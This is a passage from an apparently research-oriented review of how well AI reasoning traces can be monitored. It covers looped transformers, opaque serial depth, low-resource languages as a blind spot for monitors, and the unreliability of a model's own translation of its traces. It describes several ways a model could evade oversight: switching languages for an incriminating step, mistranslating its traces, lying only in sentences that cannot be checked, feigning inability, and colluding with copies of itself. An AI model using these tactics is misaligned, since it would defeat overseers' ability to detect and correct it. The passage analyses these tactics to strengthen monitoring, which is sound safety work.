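where $s_0$ is a set of random numbers and $r$ is the number of loops. The input $e$ enters again on every loop, which keeps the process stable. The model has only eight layers of its own, but with 32 loops it runs through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. The researchers varied the number of loops during training so that users could raise it later for hard problems. They report that more loops improved the model's reasoning scores, up to a computing load equivalent to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. Maths problems kept benefiting for longer than simpler questions did.

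Looping saves parameters, but each loop still takes computation and makes the user wait longer. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that in standard software each loop also increases the memory needed for stored activations. A fair test therefore must hold computation fixed. In *UpLoop*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held training compute fixed and found that looping raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's average score across 22 tasks from 22.99 to 27.52. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) at Meta studied models that use only some of their parameters for each token. With equal training compute, a looped model matched an unlooped one about twice its size on reasoning tests. However, *Parcae* (2026) found that the gains from adding loops after training level off predictably, and *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) suggests that returns may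 diminish because every loop reuses the same weights.

These gains are big enough to interest a company with large computing bills. They also don't require giving up the chain of thought, because a looped model still produces a token after its last loop and just does more computation before each one.

### How much can stay out of the text?

One way to compare these designs is by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that a system can run without passing through a human-readable step. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposed this measure instead of counting layers, because researchers don't agree on what counts as a layer and some layers do more computation than others.

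Researchers can measure how many steps in a row a model can compute without writing anything. They break the network into a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and count the operations along the longest path. Operations that run in parallel count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up. The definition uses the circuit with the fewest steps, but limits it to a reasonable size because a gigantic lookup table could answer any question in very few steps. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

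When a model writes its reasoning in readable text, the count starts again at every token. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as readable. Redwood Research proposed a specific standard in September 2026, and Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, presented it as a paper in November. A step in the computation has to meet these conditions:

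- The model must have started out, at that step, by learning to imitate material people can understand. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose. So does text from other models that meet the conditions, even if it has become garbled.
- The step can output only tokens that got their meaning from that early training, apart from a few markers such as the one for the end of a text. This rules out Coconut's vectors and also the 64 new symbols of Abstract Chain-of-Thought.
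- Developers must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data. For example, text that a model learned to write as a coded copy of its activations would fail.
- Training must not adjust the model by sending error signals backward through the step, as it does with Coconut's vectors. Redwood thinks the other conditions already imply this one but lists it separately because it matters so much.

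For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a context of $S$ tokens, the depth is then roughly

$$L \times \big( 4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17 \big)$$

where $\lceil\ \rceil$ means rounding up. The logarithms come from the long sums inside each layer, and the 17 covers shorter sums and single operations. Take a model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens. Since 8,192 is $2^{13}$ and 131,072 is $2^{17}$, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole model has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the length of the vectors would add only 4 per layer, or 240 in total, so making a model wider hardly changes its depth. The way it reasons makes a far larger difference:

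| What the 60-layer model does | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Writes 1,000 ordinary tokens | 5,160 |
| Writes 1,000 ordinary tokens, running all 60 layers twice before each | 10,320 |
| Produces 128 abstract tokens | 660,480 |
| Takes 1,000 latent steps | 5,160,000 |

According to Sheffield and colleagues, no openly available model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. The same formula gives the looped model of Geiping and colleagues a depth of about 650 with one loop and 10,700 with 32. A small looped model can therefore be as deep as a much larger standard one and still be within the normal range.

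Wang and colleagues write that the feedback in their full-bandwidth transformer adds no serial depth during generation (beyond constant factors), since a standard model that writes 1,000 tokens also runs its layers 1,000 times in a row. Redwood nevertheless treats it as one of the deepest designs. Both are right, because Wang and colleagues measure the whole chain of computation, while Redwood measures how much of it can run without passing through a word. The whole chain is about the same length in both models, but in the standard model it has to pass through a word at every step, and in the full-bandwidth transformer it can bypass all of them.

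### What the measure misses

Opaque serial depth doesn't change when a model's text becomes garbled. If the 60-layer model drifted into a notation nobody else could read, its depth would still be 5,160, so a low depth doesn't show that anyone can follow the trace. Redwood accepted this limitation so that a developer could calculate a model's depth from its design and training plan before training it. The researchers also expect garbled text to be easier to fix in models whose depth has stayed low. Depth also stays the same when developers train a model to do several written steps in a single pass through its layers, even though the model then writes down less of its reasoning.

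The measure also has a weakness when models send each other messages. If agents send vectors instead of text, it does count a chain that runs through several of them. But Sheffield and colleagues say it fails to track the switch from text to vectors when the agents are already deep latent reasoners. For example, a hundred such agents might each take 1,000 latent steps and then report to a coordinator that takes 1,000 more. Sending those reports as vectors only doubles the longest path, from 1,000 steps to 2,000, but the overseers lose a hundred readable reports, which may have been the only text they had.

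The count can also be too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a much higher count than other models with a similar number of layers because the count includes long chains of very light computation. Redwood considers this a flaw in its definition of the count.

A model may also leave much of its depth unused. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this when they tried to rebuild a full-bandwidth transformer's stored activations from its tokens alone, since the text doesn't include the vectors that went with it. On four maths problems with responses averaging 420 tokens, three passes over the whole text reduced the error to about 1.2 percent, and the rebuilt activations led to the same next word 99.88 percent of the time. The design allowed a silent chain hundreds of passes long, but three passes came very close to reproducing its results, which suggests that the model wasn't doing much long silent reasoning.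 However, the model was small and had never trained with more than three passes. Heavy reinforcement learning might teach a larger one to use the remaining depth.

Opaque serial depth is therefore best understood as a limit on how much hidden step-by-step reasoning a model's design allows. Whether the model does such reasoning, and whether outsiders can recover it, are separate questions that need experiments.

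### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026) writes in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that only part of the model's architecture uses it. OpenAI researchers say they limited its use to keep Astra's reasoning legible.

Astra still writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI still monitors it, so the article overstates the change when it says that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer. The article also doesn't name the studies behind its claim that looping can cut computing power by 50 to 90 percent.

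The only public number for computation depth comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who replied to the concerns by writing that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If he was counting the whole path between readable tokens, this rules out anything like a thousand latent steps in a row. But his sentence leaves out how OpenAI measures depth, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's design. Redwood asks companies with secret designs to report depth as a multiple of a model whose design is public.

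GPT-4 is also an old baseline. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced without contradicting Pachocki's statement. Depth has grown so slowly in standard models that even doubling it would normally take years of scaling.

Pachocki promised more detail about the architecture. In November 2026 Redwood was still relying on his statement and press reports, and could say only that Astra may use a looped transformer. Neither source specifies how many layers there are, how many repeat, how often they repeat, or whether hard problems get extra loops. It is also unclear whether any activations pass from the top of the stack to the next token, as they do in a full-bandwidth transformer. This matters more than the other details because,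 if they do, the depth could grow with every token the model writes.

These details would also help explain why Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Redwood considers the cause unclear, but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. Comparing Astra with an otherwise identical model trained without loops could settle the question, but only OpenAI can do that.

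Several experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra's own loops than about the precedent they set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't. Going further takes little engineering in a looped model, because a developer can deepen the hidden part of the reasoning by raising the number of loops.

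## When does a rare language put reasoning beyond a weaker monitor?

A rare language puts a model's reasoning beyond its monitor when the model has learned the language much better than the monitor has. People who know the language and are independent of the model can still read the trace, with the help of dictionaries and grammars. A low-resource language may have many speakers. Tagalog has roughly 80 million, but *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) classes it as low-resource because the Philippine internet is mostly in English.

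A trusted decoder therefore exists, but it may be scarce or slow. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety test in ten African languages, but native speakers checked the translations in only four: Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. For each of these four languages, one volunteer reviewed 20 samples.

### Why one model can read what another can't

Models learn languages mostly from web text. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers train on, is about 41 percent English and 0.0001 percent Fijian. A training set of 10 trillion tokens with the same mix would contain 10 million tokens of Fijian, roughly the length of a few dozen novels. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that large models do better with so little text because they can draw on what they learned from other languages.

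Burkert and colleagues at the language-services company RWS tested 53 models in 29 languages. Each model translated English sentences into a language and back again, and three AI judges scored how much of the meaning survived. On the 50 hardest sentences, scores fell from about 0.85 for well-resourced European languages to below 0.35 for the rarest. On the judges' original scale, 0.35 is 2.4 out of 5, where 2 means that a substantial part of the meaning is missing or wrong. Scores correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl.

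Averaged over all the languages, GPT-5.5 scored 0.82 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super scored only 0.40. A round trip tests writing as well as reading, so these scores don't directly measure how well a monitor would understand a trace. But a developer who used Nemotron to monitor GPT-5.5 would have good reason to worry about reasoning in any language other than English. The penalty for rare languages is shrinking with each generation of models, so a newer monitor may be able to read traces that an older one couldn't.

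Models of similar size can differ widely in how well they know a language. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave two small models the same school maths problems. In English, Gemma-2-9B solved 89.6 percent and Qwen2.5-7B solved 95.2 percent. In Swahili, Gemma solved 75.6 percent and Qwen solved 15.2 percent. An overseer who used English scores to choose a monitor for Swahili reasoning would have picked Qwen, the worse of the two in Swahili.

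A monitor that only partly understands a language can also miss the part that matters to an overseer. Burkert and colleagues looked for sentences that separated good translators from bad ones, and found that numbers, dates and idioms caused little trouble. Models most consistently lost track of who had done what, so that "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed". In a trace, the same error could turn a model's plan to delete a log into a remark that the log would be deleted.

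### How well do monitors cope?

The closest evidence comes from guard models, classifiers that check a chatbot's conversations for rule violations. Abdullahi and colleagues tested eight guard models and seven general-purpose models. The table shows some of their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a model catches most violations and raises few false alarms.

| Model (billions of parameters) | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in the African language |
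|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard (8) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| CultureGuard (8) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen-3.1 (8) | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.3 (70) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (671) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The middle column is closest to an overseer's situation, since the overseer would write the monitor's instructions in English. Among the nine models that scored above 90 in English, the drop in that column ranged from 11 to 29 points. The error rate depended heavily on the language. It was 19 percent for Swahili and 41 percent for Ewe, when random guessing would be wrong about half the time. Larger models usually did better, but the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard did worse than the 20-billion-parameter version in every column.

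These figures may overstate the problem a little, because Google Translate produced the African-language text and may have caused some of the errors. They also concern conversations with users, and a model's reasoning about a technical task could be harder to follow, or easier if it is full of English terms and code.

Some evidence suggests that a monitor that reads a language badly will raise too few alarms rather than too many. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave AI evaluators the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The evaluators gave higher marks in languages with less training text. In a safety test with a single pass mark, an evaluator based on Llama accepted 23 percent of the English answers and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones.

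When shown two answers to the same question, that evaluator still picked the right one 93 percent of the time in English and 87 percent in Ukrainian. Developers commonly validate evaluators with this kind of comparison, but it can't reveal that every score in a language is too high. The bias was smaller in GPT-4.1-mini, but acceptance rates on the safety questions still differed by up to 19.6 points between languages.

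Hindi, Hebrew and Ukrainian have far more text than Ewe, so this study doesn't establish how evaluators treat the rarest languages. It also doesn't show what happens when a monitor scores suspicion instead of quality. If uncertainty pushes every score up, the monitor would raise more false alarms, but if uncertainty makes it lenient, it would miss more real problems. The developer has to test the actual monitor in the actual language, and researchers seldom do this even for ordinary evaluators. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers on AI judges in a large archive of language research, but only 33 used the judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. It also found a tendency to overtrust the judges' verdicts.

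Setting a separate pass mark for each language would help, but the software must first identify the language. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English and found that a standard tool labelled 44 percent of the mixed prompts as English. Applying the wrong pass mark to those prompts raised the acceptance rate from 50 to 75 percent. Reasoning traces that mix languages, like those from DeepSeek's R1-Zero, could cause the same error by accident.

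A language switch is easier to notice than a private meaning for an ordinary word. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* gives a legibility score of zero to traces in the wrong language, even a common one, because a monitor should flag any unexpected switch. A flagged trace can then be sent to a better reader, if one exists.

### Why models mostly keep to English

Models usually reason less accurately in a rare language. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, had open-weight models reason either in English or in the language of the question. English generally gave more correct answers, and its advantage grew as the languages became rarer. The advantage was also much larger on graduate-level science than on school maths. An AI judge counted more checking, backtracking and breaking of problems into steps in the English traces.

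English also often takes fewer tokens. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that Greek took 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in the models they studied. In training, both a reward for correct answers and a penalty on length should therefore push a model towards English. Their base models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 traces, even when the question was in Greek.

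But this pressure may not change the language a model has already learned to reason in. After Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained models on Greek examples, the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98 percent of the time. One of them was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness, and 98.2 percent of its reasoning on Greek questions was still in Greek. This was a single, fairly brief training run, and Greek has much more text than Yoruba, but the result suggests that a model tuned to serve speakers of a rare language could keep reasoning in that language.

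The accuracy penalty also gives limited protection against a model that wants to avoid being read. The penalty is largest on hard problems, but a decision to conceal something may take only a sentence or two. Such a model could do most of its work in English and switch languages for the incriminating part.

### Does the written reasoning matter more in these languages?

A monitor's weakness matters less if the model would have given the same answer without its written reasoning. Resck, Sun and colleagues tested this in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), using the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. Half the subjects depended mainly on knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, and half on reasoning, such as algebra and formal logic. The corpus they used to rank the languages had about 2.8 trillion tokens of English and about 43,000 of Yoruba.

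The researchers let each of four small models reason and answer, then had another model replace a word in the reasoning with its opposite. If $z$ is the probability that the model gave its own answer before the change and $z'$ the probability afterwards, the measure of reliance is

$$\Delta \log p = \log z - \log z'$$

A large value means the answer depended on what the model had written. The researchers counted an answer as affected if this value exceeded 0.01, so a fall in probability from 99 to 98 percent was enough.

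On the knowledge questions, the mistake affected 4 percent of answers in English and 35 percent in Yoruba. Most of these models still favoured the same answer, but with less confidence. In world religions, where the trend was steepest, the share of answers that changed rose from 2 percent in English to about 10 percent in Yoruba. On the reasoning questions, average reliance hardly varied with the language.

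Resck and colleagues attribute this to how much the models can recall in each language. In English, a model often recalls a fact and ignores a mistake in its written reasoning. In Yoruba it can recall fewer facts, so it relies on its reasoning more often. The choice of language makes little difference on tasks where the model has to work out the answer either way. If this is right, written reasoning on knowledge questions is most informative about the answer in the languages that monitors are likely to read worst.

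The result calls for caution because the models produced a usable trace and answer for only 35 percent of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97 percent in English. Two of the four models almost never produced both in Yoruba. The usable Yoruba answers were right 31 percent of the time, and guessing would give 25 percent. When the researchers restricted the data to cleaner subsets, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions kept the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in three of the four subsets.

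The study also didn't test any monitors. An answer can depend on a trace that leaves out the model's real motive, so stronger reliance on the trace doesn't guarantee that a perfect reader would catch misbehaviour. The effect also seems to come from models being bad at the language. A model would have to be good at Yoruba to use it to get past a monitor, and might then recall facts in Yoruba as easily as in English. The finding is therefore more relevant to a weak model serving Yoruba speakers than to a strong model trying to evade a monitor.

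### Who could translate?

Overseers have four possible decoders. None of these studies measured all four side by side, so the comparison below is a judgement based on how each works.

| Decoder | Cost | Speed | Independence from the monitored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator | High for every trace | Hours or days | High |
| Separate translation model | Low | Seconds or minutes | High if its developer and training are separate |
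| Monitor fine-tuned on the language | Moderate at first, then low | Seconds or minutes | High if the monitored model didn't supply its training data |
| The monitored model | Low | Seconds or minutes | None |

Human translators are the natural choice for an investigation because they can explain ambiguous phrases and check each other's work. But a translator who handles 2,500 words a day would need four working days to translate a 10,000-word trace, which is too slow to stop an action in progress. Technical traces also need a translator who understands the subject, and the traces may be too confidential to send outside the company.

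A separate translation model is fast enough to run continuously, with an English-language monitor reading its output. It also doesn't need to be able to plan or understand the overseers' purposes, which makes it easier to trust. But it may translate some languages poorly. Abdullahi and colleagues used an AI-based method to score Google Translate's work out of 100. Translated conversations scored above 92 in ten African languages but only 0.38 in Tumbuka, which the team dropped. Google Translate did worse on formal text, scoring 92.4 on Igbo conversations but 42.6 on the written rules that went with them. These were translations from English, and a monitor needs translations into English, which a developer would have to test separately.

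Round-trip translation is an easy first test when no speaker of the language is available, because the overseer only has to compare English with English. It can mislead, as Burkert and colleagues acknowledge, since an error in translating out of English may cancel an error in translating back. The best scores in the rarest languages also tend to come from large general-purpose models. An overseer who uses one of these as the translator must again ask whether such a capable model can be trusted, especially if it is closely related to the monitored model.

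Fine-tuning the monitor removes the separate translation step and can work well where there is enough text. *IndicGuard* (2026), a guard model trained for ten Indian languages and English, averaged an F1 of about 0.88 in the Indian languages and 0.89 in English. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who trained models to reason in Greek rather than to monitor, give a rough idea of the effort required. They used 118,092 training examples and a single machine with eight graphics processors. Changing only the random seed moved a model's accuracy by up to 7.7 points, so a developer should train several versions before concluding that one has learned the language.

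For rarer languages, the training examples would probably have to come from machine translation, which is least reliable for those languages. To avoid this, *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups and trains a guard model on only 13 well-resourced languages, so that what it learns might transfer to the rest of each group. The overseers would still need examples in the rare language to check whether the transfer worked. They should also retest the monitor in English, because the multilingual guards PolyGuard and CultureGuard missed more violations in English than in the African languages.

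The monitored model needs none of this preparation because it can already read its own traces, and getting a translation takes only one more request. In a language with few good readers, it may also be the most accurate decoder available, but it has a stake in the result because the translation is used to monitor it.

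## Why is the model's own translation not enough?

Overseers who can't read a trace could ask the model that wrote it for an English translation. They would learn something from a translation that describes a plan to cheat, but much less from one that describes an honest attempt at the task, because a dishonest model could also have written that.

### The argument and its premises

The argument against relying on such a translation has three premises:

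1. The model knows what its encoding means.
2. The translation affects how overseers judge the model, and the model will bend the translation if that helps it.
3. Nobody else can check the translation against the trace.

If all three hold, a favourable translation looks the same as a true one, so it should hardly reassure anyone.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 traces, 20 of which contain a plan to cheat. It translates all the harmless traces correctly but reveals the plan in only 2 of the other 20. Its translations are 98.2 percent accurate, but they barely reduce the risk of missing a plan to cheat. Of the 998 traces it translates as harmless, 18 contain such a plan, a risk of 1.8 percent compared with 2 percent without a translation. If the translations were faithful, that risk would be zero.

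The overseers should still ask the model for a translation, because one that counts against the model is much better evidence than one that clears it. A model seldom has a reason to admit falsely that it planned to cheat, and both admissions in this example are true.

Overseers can't assume that the model is honest and so has no motive to mistranslate its traces, because they read the traces partly to find out whether it is honest. They might have other grounds for trust, such as a long record of readable traces that matched the model's actions. That record counts for less if the encoding appeared during training that could also have changed the model's aims. Developers can also give the model a motive to mistranslate by accident. If they penalise it whenever its translation reveals misbehaviour, they reward it for behaving better but also for leaving misbehaviour out of its translations.

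Overseers who know part of the encoding can check part of the model's translation. In the coin-flip experiment described earlier, a reader that knew only "Sun" and "Moon" couldn't have translated every trace, but it could have caught a translation of "Sun" as tails. Suppose a cover story needs five false sentences and the overseers can check a random tenth of all sentences. Their chance of catching at least one false sentence is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. The chance drops to zero if the model knows which sentences they can check and lies only in the others. Overseers can also partly check the translation against the model's actions. If the translation describes running some tests but the log shows that the model deleted them, they have reason to doubt the translation.

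The argument against relying on the model's translation is therefore strongest when the model may be dishonest and nobody checks the translation. Training the model to translate honestly, an obvious remedy, is harder than it sounds.

### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building called the SmartVault to explain the difficulty. The building protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people.

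Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect. But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation, because the footage it predicted depends on that tampering. This is the "latent knowledge" of the title, which the developers want the system to report.

To get at it, they add a reporter, which draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully about harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that this training could produce:

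- The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If a thief has taken the diamond and doctored the camera, it answers no.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that as its answer. In the same case, it answers yes.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both.

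Training can't separate the two reporters if its only guide is human judgement. Let $r(x)$ be a reporter's answer about scene $x$, and $h(x)$ the answer a person gave. A simple training score counts the disagreements:

$$L(r) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x) \neq h(x)\big]$$

Each term is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match, so lower is better. A perfect human simulator scores 0 by definition. The direct translator also scores 0 if the predictor and the people were right about every training scene. But if people labelled 10,000 scenes and got 50 wrong, the human simulator copies their mistakes and still scores 0, while the direct translator scores 50. Training therefore favours the reporter that repeats people's errors on scenes where they are wrong without knowing it.

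Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the others and then labels the scene, since the operator knows what happened. In another, AI assistants teach people more about how the world works. Both would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates the best-informed human available. That reporter would still miss a theft that relied on physics no human understood.

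A more speculative proposal is for people to adopt whatever picture of the world best predicts the footage. But this picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people could not label where the diamond was.

Developers could instead penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people interpret the world, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor and the model of human beliefs doesn't have to, so the human simulator could be simpler if the predictor is large enough. Penalising computation time has a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising because a direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

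These are worst-case arguments, because the three researchers reject a training method once they find one plausible case where it could fail. They say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce. Ordinary training might well produce a direct translator, but the developers couldn't tell from a good score whether it had.

If people reward a model for translating its traces well, they can confirm a translation only when they know from another source what the trace contains. Otherwise they can judge only whether it sounds right, and the model can satisfy them by writing what they expect the trace to contain. Even a model with no wish to deceive and no stake in the verdict could learn to tell people what they already believe.

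Encoded traces have one advantage over the vault, because developers can sometimes produce traces whose meaning they know, as with a cipher they chose themselves. Latent reasoning is harder because, as *Reflections on Neuralese* points out, there are no bilingual examples to train a translator on.

### Using a notation and describing it

A model may also mistranslate because it is unable to translate accurately. Training rewards it for the answers it reaches with a notation, but usually not for explaining the notation. Doing something and explaining it are different skills in people too. According to *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), experts often become less able to describe what they do, because practice moves the skill out of working memory.

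A model can also describe a correct strategy without acting on it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini in a simulated market. The model described correct strategies about 30 percent of the time but acted on that knowledge in only 1 of 135 judgements. The paper relates this to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do it.

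An experiment at Google DeepMind comes closest to asking a model about its own notation. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model. For each word, they trained only the vector that represents it, until using the word in a prompt produced a particular kind of answer, such as a single sentence or deliberate flattery. They then asked the model what the word meant, which none of the training examples had explained.

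The researchers tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. The new words themselves closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples. Gemma's long descriptions closed 83 percent, and the first synonym it offered closed 25 percent. A model can therefore often explain a symbol that nobody taught it to explain. The results were uneven, though. One word made Gemma use "like" very often, and its description reproduced only about a third of that effect.

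Some descriptions also worked on models but were not very informative to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers even more. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

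Another new word made Gemma give wrong answers on purpose. Gemma's description of the word mentioned truncated sentences and missing words, but didn't plainly state that the answers would be false. An overseer who relied on that description would have missed the word's main effect, even though the model had shown no sign of hiding it.

These words stood for simple habits, and a notation that developed over a long training run would probably be harder to explain. Other experiments have taught models a whole encoding. Models fine-tuned to use an encoding have usually judged traces written in it better than the original models did, but they still made mistakes.

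### Can models report their own activations?

Unlike a written notation, latent reasoning leaves no text for the model to reread when it translates, so the translation depends on whether the model can report what is happening in its activations. Researchers disagree about how well models do this.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activation pattern for a known concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added it to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models during an unrelated conversation and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which performed best, noticed and correctly identified the concept about 20 percent of the time when he injected it at the right layer and strength.

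In the capitals example, Opus 4.1 connected the injection with loudness or shouting. It also described the thought as "overly intense", a detail that Lindsey could not verify and thought the model might have made up. A fluent translation of latent reasoning could likewise mix one accurate detail with several invented ones. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, but thinks it may improve as models become more capable.

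Lindsey's definition of introspection requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. An overseer needs a translation to meet both requirements. Lindsey also excludes reports that a model could infer from its own earlier output. That exclusion suits a study of introspection but not translation, because a translator of written notation is supposed to read the output.

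Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a simpler explanation for such results, which is that the models may detect that something is unusual without being able to tell what caused it. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody changed its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection anyway, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well, so those tests did not show that the models had read their own activations.

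*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the most negative result. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed. The score was the chance that a model's report would rank a real alteration above a sham one, with ties counting as half. The models scored about 0.5007, and guessing gives 0.5.

A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, detected the alterations with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent in another. These models evidently had the information but couldn't put it into words. Training could give a model that ability, since Ferrara also tested a model fine-tuned to report this kind of change, and it correctly identified all 100 sham runs and all 100 altered runs, including alterations unlike those in its training.

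This is encouraging for developers, but the training had an unusual advantage. The researchers had made the alterations themselves, so they knew the right answer to every question and didn't have to rely on the kind of human judgement that rewards a human simulator. Nobody has the right answers for reasoning that a model develops on its own, and a model that reports planted changes accurately may not report that reasoning accurately.

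Studies of other forms of self-knowledge also conflict. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that frontier models have information about their own behaviour that outside observers can't infer, but models that did well on one task did not reliably do well on another. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models learned to predict their own simple behaviour but did poorly when the prediction required reasoning about a long output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence as mixed. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters and the more positive results often come from larger ones.

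Better introspection alone would not make a model's translation reliable. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) presents evidence that, before answering, models process information about their internal state and regulate how much of it they report. If so, a model could read its own state correctly and still report something different to its overseers.

Overseers need to know whether a bad translation comes from inability or dishonesty, because the remedies differ. If the model lacks the skill, more practice at translating or a separate decoder trained on its activations could help. If the model is misleading them deliberately, practice may only make its false translations more convincing. An unskilled model's errors should sometimes make it look worse than it is, while a dishonest model's errors should mostly make it look better. But a dishonest model can pretend to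 be unskilled by claiming not to know what an incriminating symbol means.

### What changes with a fresh copy?

An overseer could give the trace to a fresh copy of the model, with the same weights (the numbers learned in training) but no memory of the task. For latent reasoning, the overseer would also have to load the recorded activations into the copy.

Having a separate copy of the model translate the trace removes some causes of a false translation. If the original misbehaved because it read a web page containing a malicious instruction, the copy hasn't seen that page. The copy also has no unfinished plan to protect, and the overseer can ask for a translation without saying who wrote the trace or what will happen to the author. The trace can still influence the copy, for example if it contains a request to whoever translates it.

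But the copy also has anything that training built into the weights. If the original has an aim that a truthful translation would frustrate, so does the copy. The two can cooperate without exchanging messages, because the same network facing the same choice will tend to choose the same way. *Looking Inward* provides a little evidence that such cooperation can be difficult in practice. Models trained to predict themselves did not get better at coordinating with their copies. Those models were from 2024, however, and more capable ones may find it easier.

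Copies also tend to share honest mistakes, so asking ten of them is much less useful than asking ten independent translators. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.391. That gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

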